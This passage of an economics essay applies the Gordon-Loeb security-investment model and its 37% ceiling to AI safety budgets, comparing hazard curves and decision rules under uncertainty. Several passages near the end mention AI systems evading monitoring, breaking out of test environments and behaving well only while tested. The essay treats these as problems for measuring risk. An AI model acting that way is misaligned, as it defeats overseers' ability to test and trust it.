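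The ratio is lower on both sides of the peak. For example, if the first dollar returns $100, the firm can remove 99% of the risk by spending an amount equal to 4.6% of the expected loss. In the worked example, R is 12.2, so the added spending is 20.5% of the expected loss.

For the first family, Gordon and Loeb find that the highest possible ratio is

(β/(β + 1))^(β+1)

In Gordon and Loeb's cybersecurity model, the optimal budget is at most a fixed share of the loss expected without further security spending. For one family of curves, that maximum share is 25% when β, a measure of how productive the spending is, equals 1, and it approaches 1/e (about 37%) as β grows. Gordon and Loeb note that fixed costs would raise the share, and they leave open whether the 1/e ceiling holds for every smooth curve with diminishing returns.

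### Curves that break the ceiling

The 37 percent rule doesn't hold for every curve linking security spending to breach risk. Hausken published the first counterexamples in 2006, using curves with constant returns, rising returns, and returns that rise and then fall. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* that with some of these curves, the best budget jumps instead of changing smoothly as vulnerability rises.

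The best budget can exceed 37% of the expected loss if risk falls in a straight line as spending rises. Suppose each dollar removes the same amount of risk until $400,000 has removed all of it. If the expected loss is $399,000, the firm should spend nothing. If it is $401,000, each dollar prevents slightly more than a dollar of loss, so the firm should spend the full $400,000, which is almost 100% of the expected loss.

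Hausken's logistic curve has a similar effect. In an example with a potential loss of $1 million and a spending threshold of $400,000, most of the fall in risk occurs as spending rises from $345,000 to $455,000. The best budget is zero until the vulnerability reaches almost 50%, then jumps to about $472,000, or 94% of the expected loss. It then rises slowly to $491,000 when an attack would be certain to succeed without any spending.

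Many of Hausken's curves depart a long way from the original assumptions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, stays much closer to them with the family

S = v · (1 − z/Z)^n

where Z is the cost of removing the whole risk. Returns diminish throughout if n is above 1. The highest possible ratio of budget to expected loss is ((n − 1)/n)^(n−1), which approaches 50% as n falls towards 2. A firm near that limit, with an expected loss of $1 million and perfect security also costing $1 million, should spend about $500,000 and remove three quarters of the risk.

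Gordon and Loeb don't allow a curve to reach zero, so Willemson replaces the last part of the curve, beyond the best budget, with a tail that approaches zero without reaching it. If n is 2 or less, the curve also violates their requirement that its second derivative be continuous. Willemson sees no economic reason for that requirement, and without it the ratio can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

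| Curve | Exponent | Highest possible best budget, as a share of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted power law | 0.1 | 7% |
| Shifted power law | 1 | 25% |
| Shifted power law | 10 | 35% |
| Exponential | | 37% |
| Willemson's family | 10 | 39% |
| Willemson's family | 3 | 44% |
| Willemson's family | Approaching 2 | 50% |
| Willemson's family | 1.1 | 79% |
| Willemson's family | Approaching 1 (straight line) | 100% |

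All the curves in the table have diminishing returns except the straight line at the very end. The rows differ in how much of the remaining risk, as a fraction, each further dollar removes. As spending grows, this fraction falls on a shifted power law, stays constant on an exponential, and rises on Willemson's curves.

### Which curves obey it

A curve is log-convex if its logarithm is convex. For a falling risk curve, this means that each further dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk as the dollar before it, or a smaller one. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) proved that the 37% ceiling holds for every log-convex curve. *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (Baryshnikov, 2012) proved the same result independently, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022).

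The proof compares a log-convex curve with the exponential that has the same risk and slope at the curve's best budget. The last dollar of that budget reduces expected loss by one dollar on both curves, so the budget is also best for the exponential. An exponential's best budget is at most 37% of its expected loss at zero spending. As spending falls from the best budget to zero, the log-convex curve rises at least as fast as the exponential, so its expected loss at zero spending is at least as large, and the budget is at most 37% of that too.

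Krutilla and colleagues describe log-convexity as necessary for the rule, but Lelarge's theorem shows only that it is sufficient. The logistic curves fitted to the earlier worked example aren't log-convex, yet they all give optimal budgets within the rule's ceiling, of up to 2.44% of income.

Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convex curves, similar to the earlier argument about independent tests of an AI system. If a firm has many independent protections to choose from and buys the most cost-effective ones first, later dollars remove a smaller fraction of the remaining risk.

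The 37 percent rule assumes that a firm can buy protection in small increments. An indivisible tool that removed the whole risk would be worth buying at any price up to the full expected loss. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI’s New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) studies a planned Japanese scheme that gives companies three, four or five stars for security. In its model, a public rating discourages attackers, but a firm gets none of this benefit until it has spent enough to earn the next star.

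### Attackers who give up

Thresholds can appear even when the technical curve is log-convex. Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who decides how many times to try. Each attempt costs money, so once the chance of success is low enough, the attacker doesn't try at all.

In one illustration, a breach costs the defender 10 units and earns the attacker 10, and each attempt costs the attacker 1 unit. Without any security spending, an attempt has a 75% chance of success. Spending lowers that chance along Gordon and Loeb's first family, with α and β equal to 1. If the attacker always tried exactly once, the best budget would be 1.7 units, or 23% of the expected loss. An attacker free to try repeatedly would breach the undefended system 93% of the time. Attacks become unprofitable when each attempt has less than a 9.5% chance of success. Reaching that point costs the defender 6.9 units, which is the best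 budget in this case and equals 74% of the expected loss from repeated attempts on the undefended system.

Ebel and Mitra conclude that the original model generally underestimates what a defender should spend. Deterrence might work the same way on people who want to steal or misuse an AI system, but it has no obvious counterpart for accidents.

### Evidence for choosing a curve

Willemson wrote in 2006 that there was no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's families described any real case. By then Hideyuki Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura had reported evidence for the second family, from Japanese data on viruses spread by email. *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2010) calls this evidence "rather remote". Tanaka and Matsuura compared only the two original families, so another might have fitted better. They also relied on the ratio of breach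 probabilities at two levels of spending, and many curves produce the same ratio.

Such a ratio is the same at every level of vulnerability for the first family of curves but varies for the second, so a test based on it can show whether spending works better on some systems than on others. But the ratio is also constant for any other curve that multiplies v by a function of spending, including an exponential, a logistic or one of Willemson's curves. Unless the test also compares several levels of spending, it can't tell these curves apart, even though their optimal budgets peak at anywhere from 25% to 100% of the expected loss.

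In *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou accept that the 37% rule can fail when Lelarge's conditions don't hold, and say there is no absolute procedure for finding out how productive security spending is. They defend diminishing returns by arguing that sensible managers choose the best projects first. That is a good argument for diminishing returns but not for the 37% ceiling, because Willemson's curves also have diminishing returns.

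*Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (Maryland Smith Research, 2026) reports that Gordon, Loeb and Zhou still recommend a general cap of 37%, now in the context of AI-driven cyberattacks. It also lists the productivity of spending among the things that firms find hard to measure.

### The ceiling applied to AI safety

The expected loss from AI catastrophe in the worked example is 12.2% of income a year. If the hazard curve is exponential, the best budget can't exceed today's by more than 1/e (about 37%) of that loss, however effective the spending is. This is why the budget on the matched exponential peaked at about 4.5% of income, or about $1.4 trillion a year for the United States.

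Gordon and Loeb note that their rule still holds when spending can't remove part of the risk, but the 37% then applies only to the reducible part. If only half of the risk is reducible, the limit is about 2.2% of income.

The limit is useful because it depends only on the reducible risk and the value of survival, not on the elasticity. Checking against it would also have exposed the problem with Jones's reported budget of 15.8% of GDP, which is seven times the largest optimal budget under any exponential curve with his baseline inputs.

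The limit often holds even if the curve isn't exactly exponential. An average of log-convex curves is also log-convex, so uncertainty about the rate at which spending removes risk can't push the best budget above 4.5%, whatever form the uncertainty takes. The limit also applies to a problem of unknown cost, if the cost is uncertain enough that returns diminish from the first dollar.

The main exception is a distant threshold, where safety work achieves almost nothing until society spends about 7% of income on it, and the risk then falls steeply around 8%. A logistic curve with this shape gives a best budget of 9.6% of income, more than twice the limit. If the initial risk were below about 0.8% instead of 1%, the best budget would be zero. Anyone who proposes spending more than 4.5% of income against a 1% risk therefore needs an argument that later dollars will remove a larger fraction of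 the remaining risk than earlier ones.

The limit rises in proportion to the risk, from about 22% of income for a 5% risk to about 45% for a 10% risk, assuming spending could remove all of the risk. These figures are too high because the rule treats every dollar as equally painful to give up.

The limit also depends on whose losses are counted. Krutilla and colleagues describe an extension of the model that includes harm to outsiders. If that harm is 1.72 times the firm's own loss, the limit on the best budget for society rises to 100% of the firm's own expected loss. The value of survival in the worked example already covers the whole population, so an AI company that applied the 37% rule only to its own expected losses would arrive at a far lower limit.

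### Limits of the analogy

Gordon and Loeb say that their model isn't intended for catastrophic losses. They assume that a firm cares only about average outcomes, which is reasonable for a stolen customer list but not for a disaster. They expect a firm that dislikes risk to spend more than the optimal amount in their model. In Jones's model, by contrast, curved utility lowers the optimal budget.

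The original model also covers a single period, although security equipment and knowledge last for years. Krutilla and colleagues treat security as a stock of assets that wears out. The yearly cost of owning the optimal stock, including interest and depreciation, never exceeds 37% of the yearly expected loss. But if interest and depreciation come to 13% a year, the stock itself can be worth up to 2.8 times the yearly expected loss. AI safety research also builds a stock of knowledge, so spending could reasonably exceed the yearly limit while society builds up that stock.

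The largest difference between cybersecurity and AI safety is that researchers can count and compare breaches, which happen often and to many firms with different security budgets. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) model attacks that arrive in bursts. They cite a study of recorded data breaches in which models of this kind fitted better than models with independent arrivals. Even they lack enough public data on losses to model how the damage varies during a burst.

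An AI catastrophe on the scale considered here could happen only once, so nobody could compare its frequency at different levels of spending. But researchers can count smaller AI incidents, such as a model evading monitoring or breaking out of a test environment. A curve fitted to those incidents would help set the safety budget only if the work that prevents them also reduces the risk of catastrophe at a similar rate.

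## Budgets, remaining risk and welfare compared

The table shows how much the shape of the hazard curve matters by comparing four curves with the same risk, elasticity and return on the next dollar as the worked example. Net gain is the fall in total cost, s + B·δ(s), when society moves from today's budget to the best one. Both the budget and the net gain are shares of annual income in each of the ten years.

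| Matched curve | Best budget | Cost for the United States, per year | Remaining risk | Elasticity at the best budget | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.51% | $780 billion | 0.08% | 2.51 | 8.70% |
| Exponential, half the risk reducible | 1.26% | $390 billion | 0.54% | 0.19 | 4.35% |
| Power law | 0.12% | $37 billion | 0.98% | 0.01 | 0.19% |
| Logistic, 1% of the maximum risk already removed | 0.13% | $39 billion | 0.0008% | 12.7 | 12.1% |

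Removing the whole 1% risk at no cost would be worth 12.2% of income a year, which is the most any programme could gain. The best budget achieves 99% of that gain on the logistic curve, 71% on the exponential and less than 2% on the power law.

The exponential curve gives the largest optimal budget but not the largest welfare gain. Under it, risk falls slowly as spending rises, but the reduction is still worth buying, so society has to spend a lot. Under the logistic curve, a twentieth of that budget removes nearly all the risk.

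The optimal US safety budget is a little under $40 billion a year under both the power law and the logistic, but the net gain from spending it is about $59 billion a year under the power law and $3.7 trillion under the logistic. The curves also imply different values for removing the remaining risk by other means, such as slowing AI development. After the spending, doing so would still be worth 11.9% of income a year under the power law, compared with 0.01% under the logistic.

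Jones told Stanford GSB that he couldn't give the exact number for safety spending, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". All four curves support this, since even the smallest optimal budget is 12 times today's.

### The same $40 billion on each curve

Stan (September 2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a further $40 billion a year for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving depended on two stock-market listings. That is about 0.13% of US GDP. If all of it went to AI safety on top of the worked example's $3.1 billion, the four curves would give the following results.

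| Matched curve | Remaining risk | Return on the next dollar | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.88% | $10.72 | 1.35% |
| Exponential, half the risk reducible | 0.89% | $9.42 | 1.26% |
| Power law | 0.97% | $0.85 | 0.19% |
| Logistic, 1% of the maximum risk already removed | 0.0002% | $0.30 | 12.1% |

This budget is worthwhile under every curve. It is slightly above the optimum under the power law and the logistic, but the resulting loss is negligible. Under the exponential, it achieves only 15% of the possible gain, and an additional dollar of spending would still be worth almost $11.

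The two exponentials give similar results at this budget, although the optimal budget under one is twice that under the other. Whether half of the risk is unavoidable matters little for a $40 billion programme but a great deal for a $400 billion one. The choice between the exponential and the power law already matters at this budget, since the exponential removes 12% of the risk and the power law removes less than 3%.

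### Curvature at today's budget

Part of the gap between the exponential and the power law is there before anyone extrapolates at all. The two curves have the same slope at today's budget, but the slope changes at very different speeds. The curvature κ captures this difference. In terms of the curve's derivatives, it is

κ = −δ″(s) · s / δ′(s)

At today's budget, κ is 0.01 on the exponential curve and 1.01 on the power law. Spending one percent more therefore lowers the return on the next dollar by about a tenth of a cent on the exponential curve and by 12 cents on the power law.

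"Matched" curves are less alike than the term suggests, because they differ in how quickly spending beyond the next dollar loses its value.

Mrázová and Neary's *Not So Demanding* shows that any well-behaved demand function traces a smooth line relating its elasticity to its convexity, and that this line is enough to answer many questions about how firms respond to change. Hazard curves can be sorted in the same way, by their elasticity η and curvature κ. For an exponential without a floor, κ equals η, and both rise as spending grows. For a power law, both stay constant, with κ = 1 + η. In the worked example, the two curves start with the same elasticity, but the power law's curvature is higher by 1.

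Curvature would be even harder to measure than elasticity. Raising today's budget by a tenth would lower a 1% risk to 0.99900% under the exponential curve and to 0.99905% under the power law. An economist would have to detect a difference of about one in two million in the probability of catastrophe to tell the curves apart this way. A judgement about curvature therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as funders' estimates of how much worse their hundredth-best project is than their best.

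### How much of the gap is extrapolation

To isolate the effect of extrapolation, one can give two curves the same curvature as well and see how far apart their budgets still are. An exponential on which half the risk is reducible has a κ of 0.02 at today's budget. A shifted power law has the curvature

κ = η + s_c/(s₀ + s_c)

so it also reaches 0.02 if s₀ is 0.99% of income, which makes its exponent exactly 1.

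The best budgets are then 1.26% of income for the exponential and 2.50% for the shifted power law. They differ by a factor of two, compared with a factor of 21 between the exponential and the pure power law. The net gains are closer still, at 4.35% and 6.2% of income.

These two curves have the same risk and the same first and second derivatives before extrapolation begins. They then diverge because the exponential has a floor below which spending cannot reduce risk. Under the exponential, spending 1.26% of income removes 92% of the reducible risk, so further spending can reduce risk only slightly. The shifted power law has no such floor, and spending 2.50% of income still leaves a risk of 0.29%.

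The gap of two was calculated at one particular curvature. The next table shows the results at other curvatures, with the reducible share of the exponential and the constant s₀ of the shifted power law adjusted to match each one.

| Curvature κ at today's budget | Reducible share on the exponential | Best budget, exponential with a floor | Best budget, shifted power law | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
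| 0.01 | 100% | 2.51% | 2.51% | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 1.26% | 2.50% | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.51% | 1.61% | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.26% | 0.95% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.060% | 0.23% | 3.8 |
| 1.01 | 1% | 0.035% | 0.12% | 3.4 |

The shifted power law becomes an exponential in the first row and the pure power law in the last. Within any row, the two families' budgets differ by a factor of at most about 3.9. Down the columns, the budget falls by a factor of 21 on the shifted power law and 72 on the exponential. For these two families, then, curvature at today's budget affects the optimal budget far more than the shape of the curves beyond that point.

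The table also gives a rough way to split the original gap between curvature and extrapolation. Raising the exponential's curvature to that of the power law, by shrinking the reducible share, cuts its budget from 2.51% to 0.035%. Switching to the power law at that curvature then raises the budget to 0.12%. On this route, curvature accounts for more than the whole gap, and extrapolation offsets the excess. On the route down the right-hand column of budgets, curvature accounts for the whole gap. The split depends on the route, but curvature is the larger part on both.

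That isn't guaranteed for every curve. The curvature at one point doesn't determine the slope far away, and a curve could match on every derivative listed here and then go flat because the field had run out of people to hire. Even among smooth curves, the best budgets vary by more than a factor of two. One example is a logistic curve with a floor, where a quarter of today's risk is reducible and spending is already well past the threshold. With the same elasticity and a κ of 0.02, its best budget is 0.56% of income.

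### Other fields with the same difficulty

In public finance, the sufficient statistics approach uses elasticities to estimate welfare effects without specifying the full model behind them. *Sufficient Statistics Revisited* (Kleven, 2020) explains that the elasticity at today's tax rate is enough to work out the welfare effect of a small tax change, but a large change also requires knowing how much the elasticity shifts as the tax changes. Kleven doubts that economists will agree on these shifts when they have trouble agreeing on the levels of elasticities.

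The usual solution is to assume that the elasticity is constant. In the AI safety problem, this assumption gives the power law, which is no more neutral than any other choice. Kleven also criticizes formulas that express the best policy through an elasticity measured at that policy. He calls this a "trick", because knowing that elasticity requires knowing the whole curve. The condition s = η·δ·B has this form, and the elasticities it requires range from 0.01 to 12.7 in the first table of this section. Even among Jones's twelve reported cases, all of which use exponential curves, the elasticity at the best budget ranges from 0.058 to 0.70.

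For large changes, Kleven suggests approximating the total gain by assuming that the marginal gain follows a straight line between its starting and ending values. In the worked example, the net gain from one more dollar is $11.20 at today's budget and zero at the best one, an average of $5.60. Multiplying this average by the extra spending gives a net gain of 14.0% of income on the exponential, which is more than the value of removing the entire risk. The true gain is 8.70%. The approximation gives 0.61% on the power law, where the true gain is 0.19%, and 0.66% on the logistic, where it is 12.1%. These errors arise because the marginal gain is far from linear between the two budgets.

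Trade economists have met a similar problem. *New Trade Models, New Welfare Implications* (Melitz and Redding, 2015) finds that one elasticity and one observed trade share can determine the welfare gains from trade only under particular restrictions. Slight departures from those restrictions make the elasticity vary, so the two numbers are no longer enough.

The closest parallel is in climate economics, where the uncertain curve links warming to economic damage. Weitzman (2010), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, compared the standard quadratic curve with a steeper one of his own. The figures are the share of consumption that remains when every kind of harm is counted as lost consumption.

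| Warming | Quadratic curve | Weitzman's steeper curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 99% | 99% |
| 3°C | 98% | 97% |
| 6°C | 92% | 50% |
| 12°C | 74% | 1% |

Economists had fitted the quadratic curve to small amounts of warming, where it is almost identical to Weitzman's steeper curve. At a greenhouse gas concentration of 750 parts per million, the chance of losing more than half of consumption is about 0.1% on the quadratic curve and 19% on Weitzman's. He wrote that all damage functions, including his own, are "made up", especially for extreme situations.

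His probabilities for the warming itself show that a second anchor may not settle the matter, because two anchors help most with estimates between them. He used three distributions for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, each with a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. But the chance of at least 10°C is 1.4% on one, 0.1% on another and less than one in a million on the third.

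Sixteen years later, curvature is still among the first things climate modellers vary. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) treats the curvature of damages as one of two key uncertain parameters and lists convexity among the factors that matter most in determining the best carbon tax.

### Elasticity and distance from the best budget

The exponential and the power law don't always give such different results. Much of the factor of 21 comes from the very low elasticity in the worked example.

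Suppose society already spent 0.3% of income on safety, so that the elasticity were 0.3 and R were still 12.2. The best budget would be 9.3 times the starting level on the exponential curve and 6.8 times on the power law, or 2.8% and 2.1% of income. The curvatures would be 0.3 and 1.3, so the difference between them would shrink from a hundredfold to about fourfold. With an elasticity of 1, the two budgets would be almost identical, at 3.5 times the starting level.

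Welfare converges more slowly than the budgets do. With the elasticity at 0.3, the remaining risk is 0.08% under the exponential curve and 0.56% under the power law, and the net gains are 8.7% and 3.6% of income, respectively. A finance ministry could use either curve to set the budget, but its estimate of what the budget would achieve would depend on which curve it used.

An elasticity of 0.3 isn't unreasonable. Jones's baseline has an elasticity of 0.275 at its optimal budget, and Gan's equations imply about 0.16 for safety computing power. But Jones's figure applies to a society that already spends heavily, and Gan's covers only one input at one stage of AI development, so neither helps much in estimating the effect of today's small budget as a whole.

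The gap between today's budget and the best one also matters. If today's budget is already the best one, R is 1 and the best budget is the same for every matched curve with diminishing returns. In the worked example, this would be true if survival were worth about a twelfth as much, so that a person's remaining life was worth only ten years of income. The remaining risk and the total cost would then also be the same on both curves.

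People who agreed that the existing budget was exactly right could still disagree about whether it had produced a large net benefit or almost none. If the United States cut its safety spending from $3.1 billion a year to one dollar, the cost of the extra risk would exceed the savings by only about $16 million a year under the exponential curve. Under the power law, where the earliest spending achieves most of the risk reduction, the net loss would be about $73 billion a year.

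The agreement about the budget is also fragile. With an elasticity of 0.01, an R of 1.01 is enough to make the exponential call for twice today's spending, while the power law calls for 1% more. At an R of 1.1 the best budgets are 10.5 times and 1.1 times today's. The ratio between them is

(1 + ln(R)/η) / R^(1/(1+η))

and it peaks when R equals e, or about 2.72, whatever the elasticity. At that point the exponential asks for 101 times today's budget and the power law for 2.7 times, a 38-fold gap. The worked example, with its R of 12.2, is already past the worst.

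### When the stakes are higher

Beyond that peak the gap narrows, and the power-law budget, which starts much smaller, eventually exceeds the exponential one. Each tenfold increase in the value of survival adds 2.3% of income to the best budget under the exponential curve, but raises the best budget under the power law almost tenfold.

In the worked example, both curves give a best budget of 6.6% of income when R is about 700. Above that, the power law gives the larger budget. With a higher elasticity, this reversal happens at a much lower R, about 24 when the elasticity is 0.3.

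Changing the risk is one way to reach such stakes. The next table shows results for different levels of risk at today's budget, with everything else in the worked example unchanged. The last row uses the full-speed risk in Gan's model.

| Risk at today's budget | R | Best budget, exponential | Remaining risk, exponential | Best budget, power law | Remaining risk, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
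| 1% | 12.2 | 2.51% | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.98% |
| 5% | 61 | 4.12% | 0.08% | 0.59% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 122 | 4.81% | 0.08% | 1.16% | 9.5% |
| 75% | 915 | 6.83% | 0.08% | 8.55% | 70% |

With the exponential curve, society spends until the risk falls to 0.08%, whatever the starting risk, because at that level another dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety. Starting at 75% only increases the spending needed to get there. With the power law, society spends more than 8% of its income and still faces a 70% chance of catastrophe. The spending is still worthwhile because reducing the risk by five percentage points is worth about 60% of a year's income in each of the ten years.

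The last row is somewhat doubtful because, at a risk of 75%, the result depends on whether the elasticity of 0.01 describes the probability of catastrophe or the cumulative hazard. If it describes the hazard, the elasticity of the probability is less than half as large, R falls to about 420, and the exponential curve again has the larger optimal budget.

Placing a higher value on survival can also raise the stakes. Jones triples the value of the future by giving some weight to one future generation, which would raise R to 37 in the worked example. Raising R to 700 would take about 28 such generations. Growiec and Prettner find that people would permanently give up at least 10% of their annual consumption to avoid even a 1% risk. Under their assumptions of logarithmic wellbeing and a 3% discount rate, that sacrifice is as bad as losing a third of consumption for ten years, which implies an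 R of at least 41. At an R of 41, the optimal budget would be 3.7% of income with the exponential curve and 0.39% with the power law, narrowing the gap to a factor of about ten.

People who count all future generations easily reach figures above 700. Shulman and Thornley object that this reasoning would oblige the present generation to reduce the risk even at extreme cost to itself, which no democratic government could accept as policy. How extreme the cost is depends on the curve. If survival were a million times as valuable as in the worked example, the best budget would be about 16% of income on the exponential and about 97% on the power law. Spending 16% would be a heavy burden, but countries have carried heavier ones in wartime.

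Those two figures already account for each further cut in consumption hurting more than the last. The rest of this section's budgets don't, but with Jones's utility function the difference is small at the worked example's stakes. On the matched exponential, the best budget falls to 2.46% of income and the net gain falls only from 8.70% to 8.64%. The power law and logistic budgets are so small that they hardly change. The correction is larger at high stakes, where it raises the R at which the power law's budget overtakes the exponential's from 700 to about 800. It also lowers the two budgets at a 75% risk to 6.7% and 7.4%, with the power law's still larger.

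## Choosing a budget when the curve is unknown

Data could identify the right hazard curve only if the curves implied different risks at budgets society might try. The table shows the risk on three of the matched curves after a modest rise in spending and after a large one.

| Safety budget, as a share of income | Exponential | Power law | Logistic, 1% of the maximum risk already removed |
|---|---|---|---|
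| 0.01% (today) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.02% | 0.990% | 0.993% | 0.983% |
| 0.1% | 0.914% | 0.977% | 0.012% |

Doubling the budget would cost the United States another $3 billion a year without revealing the shape of the curve. Even if an economist could rerun the same decade many times and count the runs with a catastrophe, distinguishing the exponential from the power law at conventional error rates (5% for a false alarm, 20% for a miss) would take about 66 million runs at the doubled budget, or 145,000 at ten times today's budget.

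After a tenfold rise in spending, catastrophe risk is noticeably lower on the logistic curve than on the other two. But a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence for the logistic, because that outcome is about 99% likely on the other two curves as well.

Some conclusions need only weak assumptions. The econometrician Charles Manski has long worked on partial identification, which uses data and credible assumptions to narrow an answer to a range instead of a single number. If returns diminish, and today's risk and elasticity are as in the worked example, the risk at ten times today's budget must lie between 0.91% and 1%. At a budget of 1% of income, it could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. Choosing one curve inside that range because it is convenient comes close to what Manski (2026) calls "wishful extrapolation" in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*.

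### Measuring something other than catastrophe

Researchers could instead count more frequent events, such as cases where AI systems slip out of their users' control. If these incidents fell in the same proportion as the risk of catastrophe, a tenfold rise in the safety budget would cut them by 8.6% if the curve is exponential and by 2.3% if it is a power law. Researchers could tell the two curves apart by counting over a period long enough to produce about 1,460 incidents at today's rate. According to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), the Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project, logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, so five months of counting might be enough. If the budget only doubled, counting would need to last about 180 years.

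However, July's count was almost double June's, and no change in safety spending explains that. Swings of this size would hide an effect of 2% or 9%. The Observatory collects X users' posts, so its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to report problems, as InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) notes. According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the Observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves. That would improve the reporting, but usage would still be changing at the same time as spending.

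Counting incidents for longer wouldn't solve this. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that some problems of inference don't shrink as the sample grows and can be reduced only by a different type of data or a further assumption. Here the missing data are the incidents that would have happened in the same month under a different safety budget. Developers could come close to supplying them by training copies of one model with different amounts of safety work and comparing how often each copy misbehaves. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* proposes measurements of this kind for individual methods.

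Measuring misbehaviour at different levels of safety spending would give a curve for misbehaviour, and the curve for catastrophe would have the same shape if the link between the two were stable. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe falls by half a percent whenever misbehaviour falls by one percent. An exponential curve for misbehaviour then implies an exponential curve for catastrophe with half the rate, and a power law implies a power law with half the exponent. But the link could easily change as models become more capable. A model that recognises a test and behaves well only while it lasts would lower the measured rate of misbehaviour without lowering the risk of catastrophe.

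In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop of 22 experts where this problem, evaluation awareness, came up. They treat a benchmark result as a sign that a capability exists, not as a measure of how likely or harmful its use would be. It is also hard to test a risk model against past incidents, because developers tend to highlight successes, many records omit what the AI contributed, and sources disagree about the damage. Many incidents also have little to do with catastrophe. For example, number 1697 in the AI Incident Database concerns a Californian police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing.

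Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to build one part of the missing link. They showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. For each task, the experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware with help from a model that could do that task but nothing harder. Without AI, the chance was 25%. The experts put it at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that had mastered the benchmark. Only seven experts answered every question, Murray and colleagues excluded two for misreading the question, and opinions still diverged widely. Malware is also only one of six steps in the attack they describe, and none of the estimates measures the effect of safety spending.

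A language model can produce such estimates more cheaply. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) checks a model's estimates in several ways, for example by testing whether they rise with the difficulty of the benchmark task and shift consistently when attackers become more capable. These are sensible checks of direction, but they don't distinguish the exponential from the power law, because the two differ in curvature and a hazard curve with any curvature could pass.

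### The cost of using the wrong curve

Until better evidence exists, society has to choose a budget that may be wrong. If it spends the best budget for the power law but the exponential is correct, it loses about 7.5% of income a year compared with the best budget for the exponential. If it spends the best budget for the exponential but the power law is correct, it loses about 2.0%. Spending too much wastes at most the extra money, whereas spending too little can leave in place a risk whose harm is valued at several times the cost of removing it.

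| Budget | How society might arrive at it | Regret if the exponential is true | Regret if the power law is true | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Leave spending unchanged | 8.70% | 0.19% | 4.44% |
| 0.12% | Assume the power law | 7.55% | 0 | 3.77% |
| 1.38% | Minimise the largest regret | 0.97% | 0.97% | 0.97% |
| 1.85% | Give the curves equal odds | 0.28% | 1.41% | 0.84% |
| 2.51% | Assume the exponential | 0 | 2.03% | 1.02% |

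Someone who gives the two curves equal odds should minimise the average cost,

s + B · [δ_E(s) + δ_P(s)] / 2

where δ_E is the exponential and δ_P the power law. The best budget is 1.85% of income, or about $570 billion a year for the United States. It lies much nearer to the exponential's budget because averaging favours the curve on which money works. At 1.85%, the next dollar returns $1.94 on the exponential and six cents on the power law, which averages out at one dollar. Even a person who is 90% sure of the power law should spend 0.47% of income, four times that curve's own best budget.

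Averaging the two best budgets instead gives a lower figure, 1.32%. Jones's 8.1% of GDP is also an average of best budgets, since each of his ten million runs finds the best budget for a planner who already knows the inputs. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, makes the related criticism that studies drawing their parameters at random in this way show how much the answer varies but ignore any aversion the decision-maker has to uncertainty.

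### Ambiguity aversion

Economists distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from ambiguity, where they aren't. Many people dislike ambiguity more, and Lashkari asked in his 2025 discussion whether Jones's model should allow for this. He wrote down the most pessimistic version:

max over a, min over π in Π: π(a) · u_EC(a) + (1 − π(a)) · u_N(a)

Here the action a is the safety budget, and π(a) is the resulting probability of catastrophe. The set Π contains every curve that society considers possible, and u_EC and u_N are welfare with and without a catastrophe. For each budget, society assumes that the worst curve in the set is true, then picks the budget whose worst case is least bad.

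If the exponential and the power law are the only candidates, this rule gives a budget of 0.12% of income. The power law has the higher risk at every budget except today's, where the curves meet, so society plans as if the power law were certain to be true. Pessimism here means assuming that safety research is less effective, so aversion to ambiguity about the curve favors spending less, which is probably not what most people expect of a cautious rule.

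Ambiguity about the size of the danger has the opposite effect. If today's risk might be 1% or 10%, the worst case is a power law that starts from 10%, and the budget rises to 1.16%. The effect of precaution on the budget therefore depends on what is uncertain.

### Minimax regret

Manski also considers a rule for planners who can't credibly attach odds to the possible theories but don't want to plan only for the worst. Minimax regret compares each budget with the best one under every curve and picks the budget whose largest shortfall is smallest. If C(s, δ) = s + B·δ(s) is the total cost, the rule is

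min over s, max over δ: C(s, δ) − min over t of C(t, δ)

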